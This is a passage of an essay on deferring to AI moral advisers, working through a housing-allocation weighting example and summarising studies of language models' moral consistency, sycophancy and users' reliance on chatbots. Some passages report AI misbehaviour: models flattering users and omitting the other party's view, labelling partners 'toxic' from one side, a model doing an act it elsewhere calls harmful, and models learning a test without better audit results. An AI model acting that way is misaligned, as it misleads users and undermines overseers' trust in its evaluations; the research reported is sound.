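A pilot with half a minute to avoid a collision would struggle to catch TCAS's errors and could easily overrule sound advice, so a near-total ban on overrides makes sense. It is harder to decide whether a housing officer should be able to overrule a system, because that depends on how often the system is wrong. If nobody can say which family should have had the flat, there is no way to count the system's errors or the officer's wrongful overrides. Keeping an officer in charge may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as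 having someone who can answer to applicants, but it won't necessarily reduce errors.

### How far the comparison goes

Airline pilots have good reason to rely on their machines partly because people agree about what the machines are for. Nobody on either aircraft at Überlingen wanted to crash, and the two sets of advice differed only on how to avoid a collision. Two housing officers, however, can agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about *w*.

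Pilots also get quick feedback. An altimeter shows within seconds whether an autopilot is holding its altitude. When something goes badly wrong, investigators can use flight recorders to find out why and recommend changes to the rules, as the BFU did. When a family wrongly misses out on a flat, investigators have no similar evidence to examine.

Regulators certify aircraft and their equipment before airlines may use them, and pilots need licences and regular tests. The captain of the Boeing had passed a simulator check six days before the accident and had trained on TCAS the previous November. Even so, gaps in training contributed to the loss of Flight 447. People who ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague or put a parent in a care home have usually had no training in checking its advice, and no regulator has certified that it answers such questions well.

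Most moral advice therefore lacks the agreed goals, quick feedback, certification and trained supervisors that justify relying on an autopilot. The comparison works best for empirical deference. A council could test whether its software reads floor plans correctly, send doubtful files to an officer, and have someone investigate serious mistakes. The comparison also works fairly well for derivative deference if the council has set the weights itself and can check that the software applies them. But if a vendor's update changed *w* from 2 to 3, the flat would go to A instead of B, and no instrument in the office would show the problem.

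## Whether anyone can tell that a moral adviser is reliable

Enoch's argument for deferring works only if the adviser is wrong less often than the person deferring to it. A council can check a prediction that a family will be evicted against what happens, but it can't check in the same way whether its software puts the right family first.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that moral experts are unusually hard to identify because nobody can check their answers independently. In a podcast interview, *Are there moral experts*, she compares them with weather apps. If an app forecasts rain in the next 30 minutes, anyone can check by going outside, without knowing any meteorology. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree on a moral question, people can only compare the two answers with their own moral judgement.

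Howell presents the problem as a dilemma. Judging an adviser's track record requires already being able to recognise the right answers. People who need the adviser therefore can't judge its record, and those who can judge it seem not to need the adviser.

### Marking an adviser against one's own answers

Counting how often an adviser agrees with one's own judgments is a poor way to measure its reliability. Suppose the housing officer judges 100 yes-or-no cases, gets 90 right without knowing which, and uses all 100 answers to mark three advisers.

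| Adviser | Real errors | Agrees with the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0 | 90 times |
| Wrong in the same 10 cases as the officer | 10 | 100 times |
| Wrong in 10 other cases | 10 | 80 times |

If the officer scores advisers by how often they agree with the officer's own judgments, an adviser that shares the officer's prejudices will score higher than one that is always right. One of McGrath's interviewers raised the same worry. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still tell who has a good one, but people who are unreliable about morality will tend to pick unreliable experts, because those are the ones who agree with them.

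McGrath thinks ethics and weather differ only in degree. Immoral policies may make a society worse off, for example, so unrest is some evidence of injustice. Some philosophers look for similar evidence in private life, such as whether people's lives improve after they follow someone's advice. This could work for advice about a quarrel between sisters. It works less well when doing the right thing makes a person's life worse, as it often does for people who report their employer's wrongdoing. In the housing office, the officer gets the advice, but any harm from it falls on a family the officer may never see again.

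McGrath also suggests a better method, which is to look at past disagreements. If I have usually ended up agreeing with you after further reflection, I have some reason to think you are right about whatever we disagree on now. Enoch has this kind of evidence about Alon. Sharing the officer's prejudices doesn't make an adviser look more reliable by this method, because it counts only their disagreements.

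The method is riskier with a chatbot. Park and colleagues had a language model use the same value to argue for opposite decisions, so an officer who changes their mind during a conversation may only have been persuaded by a good argument for the wrong decision. It would be safer to note the disagreement, return to the file a month later, and decide again without rereading the advice.

### Checking the cases one judges well

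Howell argues that people who can check an adviser may still have a use for one. A person who is a good judge of a certain range of values can establish the adviser's record within that range, and then defer to the adviser on a matter outside it.

Judging an adviser by their record works well when the difficulty lies in the person seeking advice. Tom and Sara, the couple wondering whether to ask his parents for more wedding money, may be good judges of other people's weddings. If their friend has been right about those, they have reason to trust the friend about their own, where their interests bias them. The friend's record still applies because the question is of the same kind.

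Testing the software on easy cases works less well when the difficulty lies in the number of factors. Suppose the officer checks the software's answers on 100 easy pairs of applicants and finds no errors. If the software were wrong on 3% of such pairs, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The officer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate on easy pairs is below about 3%. In general, after *n* cases with no errors, the rate is probably below roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 cases. This assumes that the pairs are a random sample of easy ones and that the officer's own answers are correct.

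The result is very weak evidence of how well the software judges hard pairs. In the easiest pairs, one applicant scores at least as high as the other on every factor and higher on some, so any formula that adds up the scores with positive weights will get them right. A version of the software with *w* set at 1 and another with *w* set at 3 would both score 100 out of 100. They would still give the flat to different families, because A beats B only if *w* is above about 2.2.

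The officer can learn more from pairs that involve a trade-off but still have a clear answer. Suppose applicant C scores 9 on the first three factors and 5 on the other five. If the officer is sure that C should come ahead of B, who scores 6 on everything, then *w* must be above 0.56. Applicant D scores 7 on the first three and 1 on the rest. If the officer is sure that B should come ahead of D, *w* must be below about 8.3. These judgements narrow the range, but *w* could still be 2 or 3. A pair that could distinguish those two values would be about as hard to judge as A and B.

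A fixed formula at least applies the same weights to easy and hard cases, but a chatbot may not, so its record on cases with two factors is weaker evidence of how it will handle cases with forty.

Jones and Schroeter argue in *Moral Expertise* that moral expertise usually has several components and is limited to particular domains. They think doubts about it seem stronger than they are because philosophers focus on verdicts about what is right all things considered. On their view, it should be easier to identify someone who is good at noticing when a landlord is exploiting a tenant than someone who is right about everything. But if expertise is this limited, a good record in one domain gives less support for deferring in another. The account also helps little with decisions that have many factors, because these require the overall judgement that Sreenivasan thought scarce.

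### Relying on other people's checks

Howell also points out that people trust scientists without checking their records, relying instead on what others say about them or on the reputation of a journal or research institute. In the most advanced areas of science, only a handful of people can evaluate each other's work, and everyone else sensibly defers. People also ask strangers for directions without first checking that they are reliable. Requiring proof of reliability before trusting any source would lead to an infinite regress, because the proof would have to come from another source, which would need its own proof. Sliwa objects that anyone who needs an independent check before trusting a friend's moral judgement would need one before trusting their own.

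These replies show that demanding proof is unreasonable, but not that an untested adviser deserves trust. It is reasonable to trust a stranger's directions because most people know their own town and a wrong turning soon becomes obvious. Trust in a journal ultimately rests on an experiment that could have failed, but trust in a moral adviser rests on people having liked its answers.

Credentials don't show that a moral adviser is reliable either. Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would nearly qualify. Philosophy professors fully meet the criteria and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. A chatbot also does well on these criteria,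 since it can explain the theories, point out fallacies and answer at any hour, but they are just as weak a guide to its reliability.

### Asking the same question twice

People can spot some errors without knowing the right answer, such as when an adviser contradicts itself. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT more than once whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

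An adviser's inconsistency gives a minimum for its error rate. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each worded in two ways that should make no difference, and gives opposite answers to 20 of them. One answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of its 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong. That is half the rate at which its answers changed with the wording. This test gives no maximum error rate, because an adviser could give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

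In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. An officer who asked such a model whether to move a family up the list, and then whether to leave it where it was, might get "no" both times. The models also preferred doing nothing to acting, more strongly than the people in the study did. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

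Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test of consistency. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each dilemma in several ways that kept the central conflict the same. Four others then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict.

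| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the same question again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view from which the story was told | 24.3% |

Small edits to a story changed the verdicts about as much as asking again did, but retelling the story from another point of view changed them much more. The format of the task had the largest effect. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between formats that differed in, for example, whether the model gave its explanation before or after its verdict.

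If each quarrel has one right verdict, the 24.3% means that at least 12% of the answers were wrong, averaged over the original and retold versions. That assumption is doubtful for some quarrels. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, especially where the model had blamed nobody, and two verdicts on such a case may be equally defensible. The figures come from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

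*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reports steadier answers to a simpler kind of question. It asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour lying in the rain or a healthy spaniel standing in the same rain in its waterproof coat. Rewritten versions of 262 questions gave similar results, though the researchers caution that other rewordings might not. Stable answers are little proof of reliability, because a model that always attended to the spaniel first would also be stable, even though that choice would ruin the painting.

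### Changing details that shouldn't matter

A good adviser should also ignore factors that are irrelevant to the decision. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case after an irrelevant change. This test avoids what the paper calls an "acute bootstrapping problem", in which one language model grades another's moral competence even though nobody has established that the grader is competent.

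Irrelevant details do more damage when the adviser has to find the relevant ones itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier tests for using short scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant features. Language models generally did better on those scenarios than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several of the models did significantly worse than people. A real housing file is more like the second kind, with a note about a violent former partner somewhere among the rent statements.

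An adviser may also tell its user what they want to hear. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked models whom to save in a medical emergency, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user said which group they would prefer to save. Preferences for the young and for the old had unequal effects on the models' choices. This mostly held across ten phrasings, and for GPT-5.2 it held in all ten. People might disagree about whether an adviser should take such a preference into account, since derivative deference requires it to apply the user's values and impartial triage requires it to ignore them. Either way, it is hard to justify giving more weight to a preference for one age group than to the opposite preference.

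The study also shows how much advisers can differ before anyone tries to influence them. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 chose the younger group in 57.2% of trials and Grok 4.1 in 90.0%. If both faced the same cases, they must have disagreed on at least about a third of them. Someone who consulted only one of them would not have seen the disagreement.

Another test checks whether an adviser's preferences fit together. Suppose three applicants have these scores:

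| Applicant | Medical need | Overcrowding | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 6 | 9 |

An adviser that favours whoever is ahead on more factors will put E above F, F above G and G above E. Whoever gets the flat, the adviser would have preferred someone else. Philosophers call preferences transitive when they never run in a circle like this. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests language models for transitivity. A formula that adds up points always passes, whatever its weights. An adviser that compares each pair by their few most striking differences can fail, and this becomes a serious risk as the list of factors grows.

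*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise judges models by the structure of their choices rather than by comparing them with people. It concludes that AI agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, meaning they have no stable set of values for developers to align with human ones.

All these tests still need some moral judgement, because someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. The weather rarely matters to who was at fault in a quarrel, but the narrator's point of view might. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies features known to change people's verdicts, such as how close the parties are to each other. Many people think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger, so they would want an adviser to take closeness into account. But a housing officer's decision should not depend on whether the officer is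 related to the applicant. Each use of an adviser therefore needs its own list of irrelevant details.

### Comparing advice with settled judgements

People who can't judge an adviser's answers to hard moral questions can still check its answers to obvious ones. *Recognition Without Authorization* comes close to such a test. It compared four models' advice with the most popular human advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. In 153 of these posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments used language in favour of leaving the relationship. Where those 153 posts involved abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did.

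The models often identified the same problems as the human commenters and used words such as "gaslighting" about as often. But they were more likely to say that the writer deserved respect than to advise leaving. The gap between the models and the commenters roughly doubled as agreement among the commenters rose from 50% to 80%. If uncertainty alone explained the models' caution, one would expect the gap to shrink as the cases became clearer.

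The researcher chose these models partly because they cost less to run than the most advanced ones. The human baseline was also extreme. The forum's voting system rewards blunt, confident advice, and its members tend to assume that the writer can afford to leave. The researcher therefore uses the forum as a baseline for measuring differences, not as a moral standard. A friend who recommended leaving half as often as these commenters might give better advice in some cases and dangerously weak advice in others.

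Settled opinion can also be wrong. McGrath mentions that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time in thinking that animal suffering mattered, as was John Stuart Mill in his views on the position of women. An adviser that agreed with either of them would have failed a test based on the consensus of the day. This kind of test is best at catching gross errors, such as a recommendation to ignore a child in danger. An adviser that departs from common opinion on a disputed question may be right.

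### Grading the reasons

People who can't agree on the right verdict may still agree on whether the reasoning is good. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But these ratings measure how the advice strikes readers, and someone who can't weigh forty factors can't tell from a well-written answer whether the adviser weighed them properly.

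*MoReBench* (2025) used expert graders' standards instead. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular person's interests, or penalise it for recommending something illegal. Each criterion had a weight from −3 to +3.

To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, the researchers had two groups of experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. The researchers then used another language model to grade the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering.

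| What the criteria covered | Average share met |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Giving practical help | 50.1% |
| Explaining how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |

Models scored lowest on the skill that matters most when a decision has many factors. The best model met 65.1% of the criteria for that skill and the worst met 26.9%. Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests didn't predict a model's results, so progress in mathematics alone isn't evidence of better moral reasoning.

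All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores probably understate what some of them could do. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. A model that considered a child's schooling without writing it down would have got no credit for it. For some companies' models, the researchers could grade only a summary of the reasoning.

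A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tested whether models could reason within a given moral theory. On average, the models met 65.9% of the criteria for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. This matters for derivative deference because a model may apply some users' values less well than others'. If a utilitarian checked the adviser and recommended it to an Aristotelian friend, it might be less reliable for the friend.

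Even when a model gives good reasons, it may be imitating moral reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Julia Haas and colleagues on the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. An officer who only wants the right answer to a common dilemma does not need to know which it is doing. But eight factors scored from 0 to 10 allow more than 200 million combinations of scores, so most applicants' files will not closely match anything a model has seen. The facsimile problem therefore matters more as the number of factors increases.

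Changing a fact in the file and asking again can help expose imitation. Suppose the adviser puts B first and cites the children's schooling. If the officer removes the children from the file and the adviser still argues for B just as confidently, now citing the journey to work, its stated reasons are poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

### Good advice and good conduct

McGrath's interviewers mentioned studies of whether professional ethicists live up to their own views. For example, ethicists are more likely than other people to think that everyone should give to charity, but they don't give more. McGrath compared them with doctors who smoke outside a hospital. Nobody doubts the doctors' medical knowledge because they smoke, and an ethicist's advice might likewise be better than their behaviour.

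The distinction matters much more when the adviser will also act. An officer who only reads the software's recommendation can ignore how it would behave, but a council that lets an AI agent correspond with applicants and send out offers needs to know. Good answers to questions about ethics may not tell it enough. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a model that had carried out an act often called it harmful when asked separately.

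Training these systems to give moral advice can also change how they behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On one test, in which the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas, this reduced their misbehaviour to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their results in separate audits. A high score can therefore mean that a model has learned the test, which is a further reason not to rely on a record built from one kind of case.

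Anthropic's later assessment was more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affected its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A council that wanted to delegate housing allocations would therefore do better to watch the agent handle closed files from start to finish, with none of its letters sent, than to ask it what a fair housing officer would do.

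## How far people rely on machine moral advice

People generally say they trust machines less than they trust people on moral questions. But when researchers show them a machine's advice, they change their answers, often by about as much as they would for a human adviser. Stated trust is therefore a poor predictor of how far people will defer.

### Less trust, similar influence

In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people were averse to machines making moral decisions, apparently because they thought machines had no inner experience. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that this aversion extends to machines that only advise. Across four studies with 2,604 people, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Even when they agreed with an AI's recommendation, they expected to disagree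 with it more in future than with a human adviser.

Participants trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advice was utilitarian. In the first study, 1,008 people read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A utilitarian adviser recommends the sacrifice because more people survive, while a deontological adviser, who puts duties and rights first, rejects it because killing is wrong even when it does some good. Participants also expected AI to give the utilitarian answer. Points formulas are not necessarily utilitarian, but they also let a gain in one place make up for a loss in another, so people may distrust them for the same reason.

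*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) measured how much 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted moral advisers and were influenced by them. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. But their own judgements moved towards the AI's advice, most of all when it was deontological.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In a 2023 study, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and they showed these answers to participants. The advice changed how acceptable participants found the sacrifice, whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

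### A laptop promised to an uncle

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people follow machine advice because its reasons persuade them or because they defer to it. They used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that they could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. The advice supported either the generous option, such as keeping a promise to an uncle, or the selfish one. Participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous).

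Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points lower than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as slightly more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but the study detected no difference in how much the two influenced them. However, the published statistics are compatible with a difference of up to about 13 points, as large as the effect of the advice itself. The claim that people and machines are equally persuasive therefore depends a good deal on other studies that found the same thing, such as the one by Krügel's team.

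The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. After answering a dilemma, 490 people asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38.

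Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma, and participants answered it again. The published regression implies these average changes:

| Earlier answers from AdviceAI | After generous advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |

The useless version was at least as persuasive as the useful one, and the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. Participants still trusted the useless version less at the end, so they remembered the potted plants. But their rating of its advice had risen from −33 to about 1 after one sensible answer.

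In the third experiment, 663 people used the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways. Some participants got the same reasons as before. Others got no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma that made the advice about as long. The rest got absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

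| What came with the recommendation | Average change |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards it |
| No reasons | About 7 points towards it |
| Absurd reasons | About 7 points away from it |

The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant. Good reasons may have added a little, but most of the effect seems to have come from the recommendation itself. The backfire effect of absurd reasons is less certain, because the researchers had not predicted it. Participants who got good reasons credited them with prompting more rethinking than the other groups reported, but they did not change their answers significantly more than those who got none. Most participants denied that AdviceAI had affected their answers.

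Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and defer if it seems good enough. This is reasonable, but the results also fit a more careful way of using advice. In the second experiment, the useless adviser finished by giving reasons, which people can judge for themselves whatever the adviser's record. In the third, the adviser that gave no reasons had just answered several questions well, so participants had some grounds for trusting it. None of the experiments tested whether people would follow a recommendation without reasons from an adviser that had been talking nonsense, which would look much more careless.

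The effects were also modest. In the third experiment, the average answer of people who got good reasons or none fell from 25 to 17, so on the whole they still thought the laptop should go to the uncle. A shift this size would change a decision only for someone already close to the middle of the scale.

Checking for obvious faults works well for catching absurdities such as sentient laptops, but it would not help a housing officer notice that a vendor had chosen the wrong value for *w*, because the ranking would still look sensible.

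### When reasons make a difference

Landes and colleagues describe another experiment, which Krügel's team published in 2026. Participants read a single sacrificial dilemma and a screenshot that appeared to come from ChatGPT, which gave either a recommendation alone or a recommendation with a short justification. Adding the justification again made no difference.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached a different result. They work at a neuroscience laboratory run by the Russian bank Sberbank, and had 165 people answer 18 dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save others. A control group answered alone. The other participants first heard answers from one of three sources:

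- several other people on a video call, all of them working for the researchers
- a synthetic voice that participants believed was an AI
- the same kind of voice, adding a sentence or two of moral reasoning

In 12 of the dilemmas, the source gave an answer the researchers expected most participants to reject. The AI that gave reasons swayed people more than the AI that did not, and about as much as the human group.

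The measure behind this result is confusing. Venerina and colleagues calculated how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. But they took the predicted answers from the control group and scripted the advice to oppose that group. On that description, a small distance should mean people had resisted the advice. However, interviews with some participants support the researchers' interpretation. People who heard the AI's advice without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as poorly trained, while some of those who heard reasons described it as a guide.

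Participants also wrote each answer on an individual form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among people who heard the AI give reasons. People seem to have gone along with the group out loud while keeping their own opinions. The AI put them under less social pressure, so any influence it had is more likely to have changed their actual opinions. But participants filled in the forms during the same session, so the answers don't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

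If the result is sound, it may be compatible with the others. The AI in Moscow kept giving answers that sounded wrong, and without reasons, people had little to counter their impression that it was faulty. AdviceAI's unexplained recommendation to take the extra $100 was selfish but not strange. Reasons may therefore matter most when the advice would otherwise seem wrong at a quick look. A correct ranking based on eighty factors could well surprise an officer, so a short explanation might persuade them to accept it even if the explanation left out most of the factors.

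### Advice that flatters

Chatbots also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 language models using 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases. The voters may have misjudged some of the posts, but probably not half of them.

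Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read a conflict and a response from either a flattering or a non-flattering AI, and answered as if the conflict were their own. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two chatbots over eight rounds. Both groups then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Difference between flattering and non-flattering AI | Written conflict | Own conflict |
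|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. Both groups used an AI, so the study doesn't show how either kind of advice compares with having none. It also measured what people intended to do rather than whether they apologised.

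This is an unusual kind of reliance, because the person already held the opinion and defers to the machine about how sure to be. The machine may increase the person's confidence partly by leaving factors out. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who wanted help weighing everything that mattered would then be weighing fewer factors without knowing it.

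Participants in both experiments rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings may therefore make it more flattering without meaning to.

This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that people most often wanted to ask the adviser that argued from their own values for the opposite decision. But their participants were choosing an adviser for someone else's dilemma, such as whether to accept a promotion, and had no behaviour of their own to defend. People may welcome a second opinion about a job more readily than one about whether they treated their sister badly. The researchers also used a questionnaire about values to infer which decision each participant would favour, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed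 to contradict them.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Myra Cheng, who led the work on flattery, also led *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of 140,834 messages that 52 people in the United States had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model sorted the personal questions by whether the user wanted an answer or help in reaching one. For example, someone who asks whether their manager was unfair to criticise them wants an answer, while someone who asks what might make such criticism fair or unfair wants help in judging it themselves.

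The share of requests for answers rose steadily over the period. Its correlation with time was 0.80, which measures how consistent the rise was, not how large. Requests for a decision became more common, while requests for a range of options became less common. In two public collections of chats, users who wanted to understand someone or judge whether something was right asked for the answer outright more than 90% of the time.

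Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most common use of the chatbot. As a group, they ranked getting different perspectives as their second most common use, but it was second to last in their messages. They ranked having the chatbot make a decision fourth, although it was the most common use in their messages.

After seeing their results, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. One participant described getting "decision overwhelm" and wanting something else to take care of it. That sounds much like having too many factors to weigh, although the study did not record how many factors each question involved.

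These 52 people are not typical. Of the 932 who started the initial survey, 139 qualified, mainly by using a chatbot regularly for personal matters, and only 52 of those shared their data. Many of their questions had little to do with morality, such as what their fitness goals should be. A person may also ask a chatbot who was right and then ignore the answer.

How often people ask for answers also depends on whom or what they are talking to. In one experiment, 520 people who were facing a decision each discussed it with either an AI or what they took to be another person. Requests for answers made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed person. The supposed person was a language model playing a human, so part of the difference may come from how it wrote. In a three-week study with 1,015 people, such requests made up 5.4% of messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5%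 to one that challenged its users, and 4.4% to a balanced one.

Developers could reduce this kind of reliance. When the researchers told language models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, the models gave fewer verdicts. The researchers also trained some models to give fewer verdicts and asked 200 people to compare those models' responses with ordinary answers. Overall, people preferred the answers with verdicts, but they chose the trained models' responses when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

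### How often reliance becomes extreme

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team used Claude to rate how likely each conversation was to give the user false beliefs, replace their value judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values.

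Severe cases of each kind were rare. The most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases involving value judgements, in which users systematically handed their moral judgement to the chatbot, appeared in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Even at the lower rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 such cases daily.

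About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Where value judgements were at risk, users almost always asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Claude had heard only one side of the story, which would give even a good judge of relationships little basis for such a label.

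Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of the risky conversations more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that the chatbot had already distorted users' value judgements or actions, probably because those signs included expressions of regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings are therefore a poor test of whether someone relies on a machine too much, because they can reveal only the harm that people notice.

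The study could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it would have missed anyone who took bad advice and never mentioned it again. It also covered only one company's chatbot. A high risk rating does not mean the user was harmed, and the researchers do not consider deference harmful in itself.

### From asking to letting it act

Park and colleagues found that people are more cautious about letting a chatbot act than about consulting it, with drafting a message in between. Participants rejected every adviser in 27% of the drafting choices, though these involved different situations from the other tasks.

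Some of the tasks affected other people, such as screening job applicants or moderating online content. For these, participants rejected every adviser in 40% of choices when it would act alone. In the other 60%, they were willing to let a chatbot act after seeing its advice on just eight dilemmas, none of which was about screening or moderation. They were hardly more reluctant than for personal tasks such as answering a hostile comment, where they rejected every adviser in 37% of choices. The study did not survey the job applicants, who might have objected more.

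Participants with stronger values were more likely to want to write for themselves. The third of participants whose values differed most in strength rejected drafting help in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the third whose values differed least. People with a clear sense of what matters may need an adviser less, or may see more ways the advice could go wrong.

People can hand over more to a machine than they mean to. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of real conversations that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They had been free to edit or discard every draft, but that did not help much when they approved the wording without asking whether it was what they wanted to say.

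### Too few factors and no right answer

Researchers can't show that people rely too much on moral advice without knowing how reliable the advice is. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, some participants got generous advice and others got selfish advice about the same dilemma. If there was a right answer, one group moved away from it, which shows that moral advice can lead people astray. It doesn't show that people rely too much on real chatbots, which may recommend the better option most of the time. If both options were morally acceptable, neither group made a mistake.

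The dilemmas were also simple. The laptop case involves a promise, an extra $100 and an uncle's feelings, which anyone can keep in mind at once. With forty factors, people may defer more because they are less confident in their own answer, or less because they can't follow how the machine reached its answer. Landes and colleagues think it plausible that people would be especially likely to defer on complicated medical dilemmas, and they leave testing advice on dilemmas of varying complexity to future research.

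Researchers could test this with pairs of housing applicants in which one is ahead on some factors and behind on none, so that the right choice does not depend on *w*. They could give officers pairs with three, eight or forty factors, and have the software recommend the wrong applicant in some of them. Any officer who followed a wrong recommendation would have relied on it too much, and the results would show whether this happened more often as the number of factors grew.

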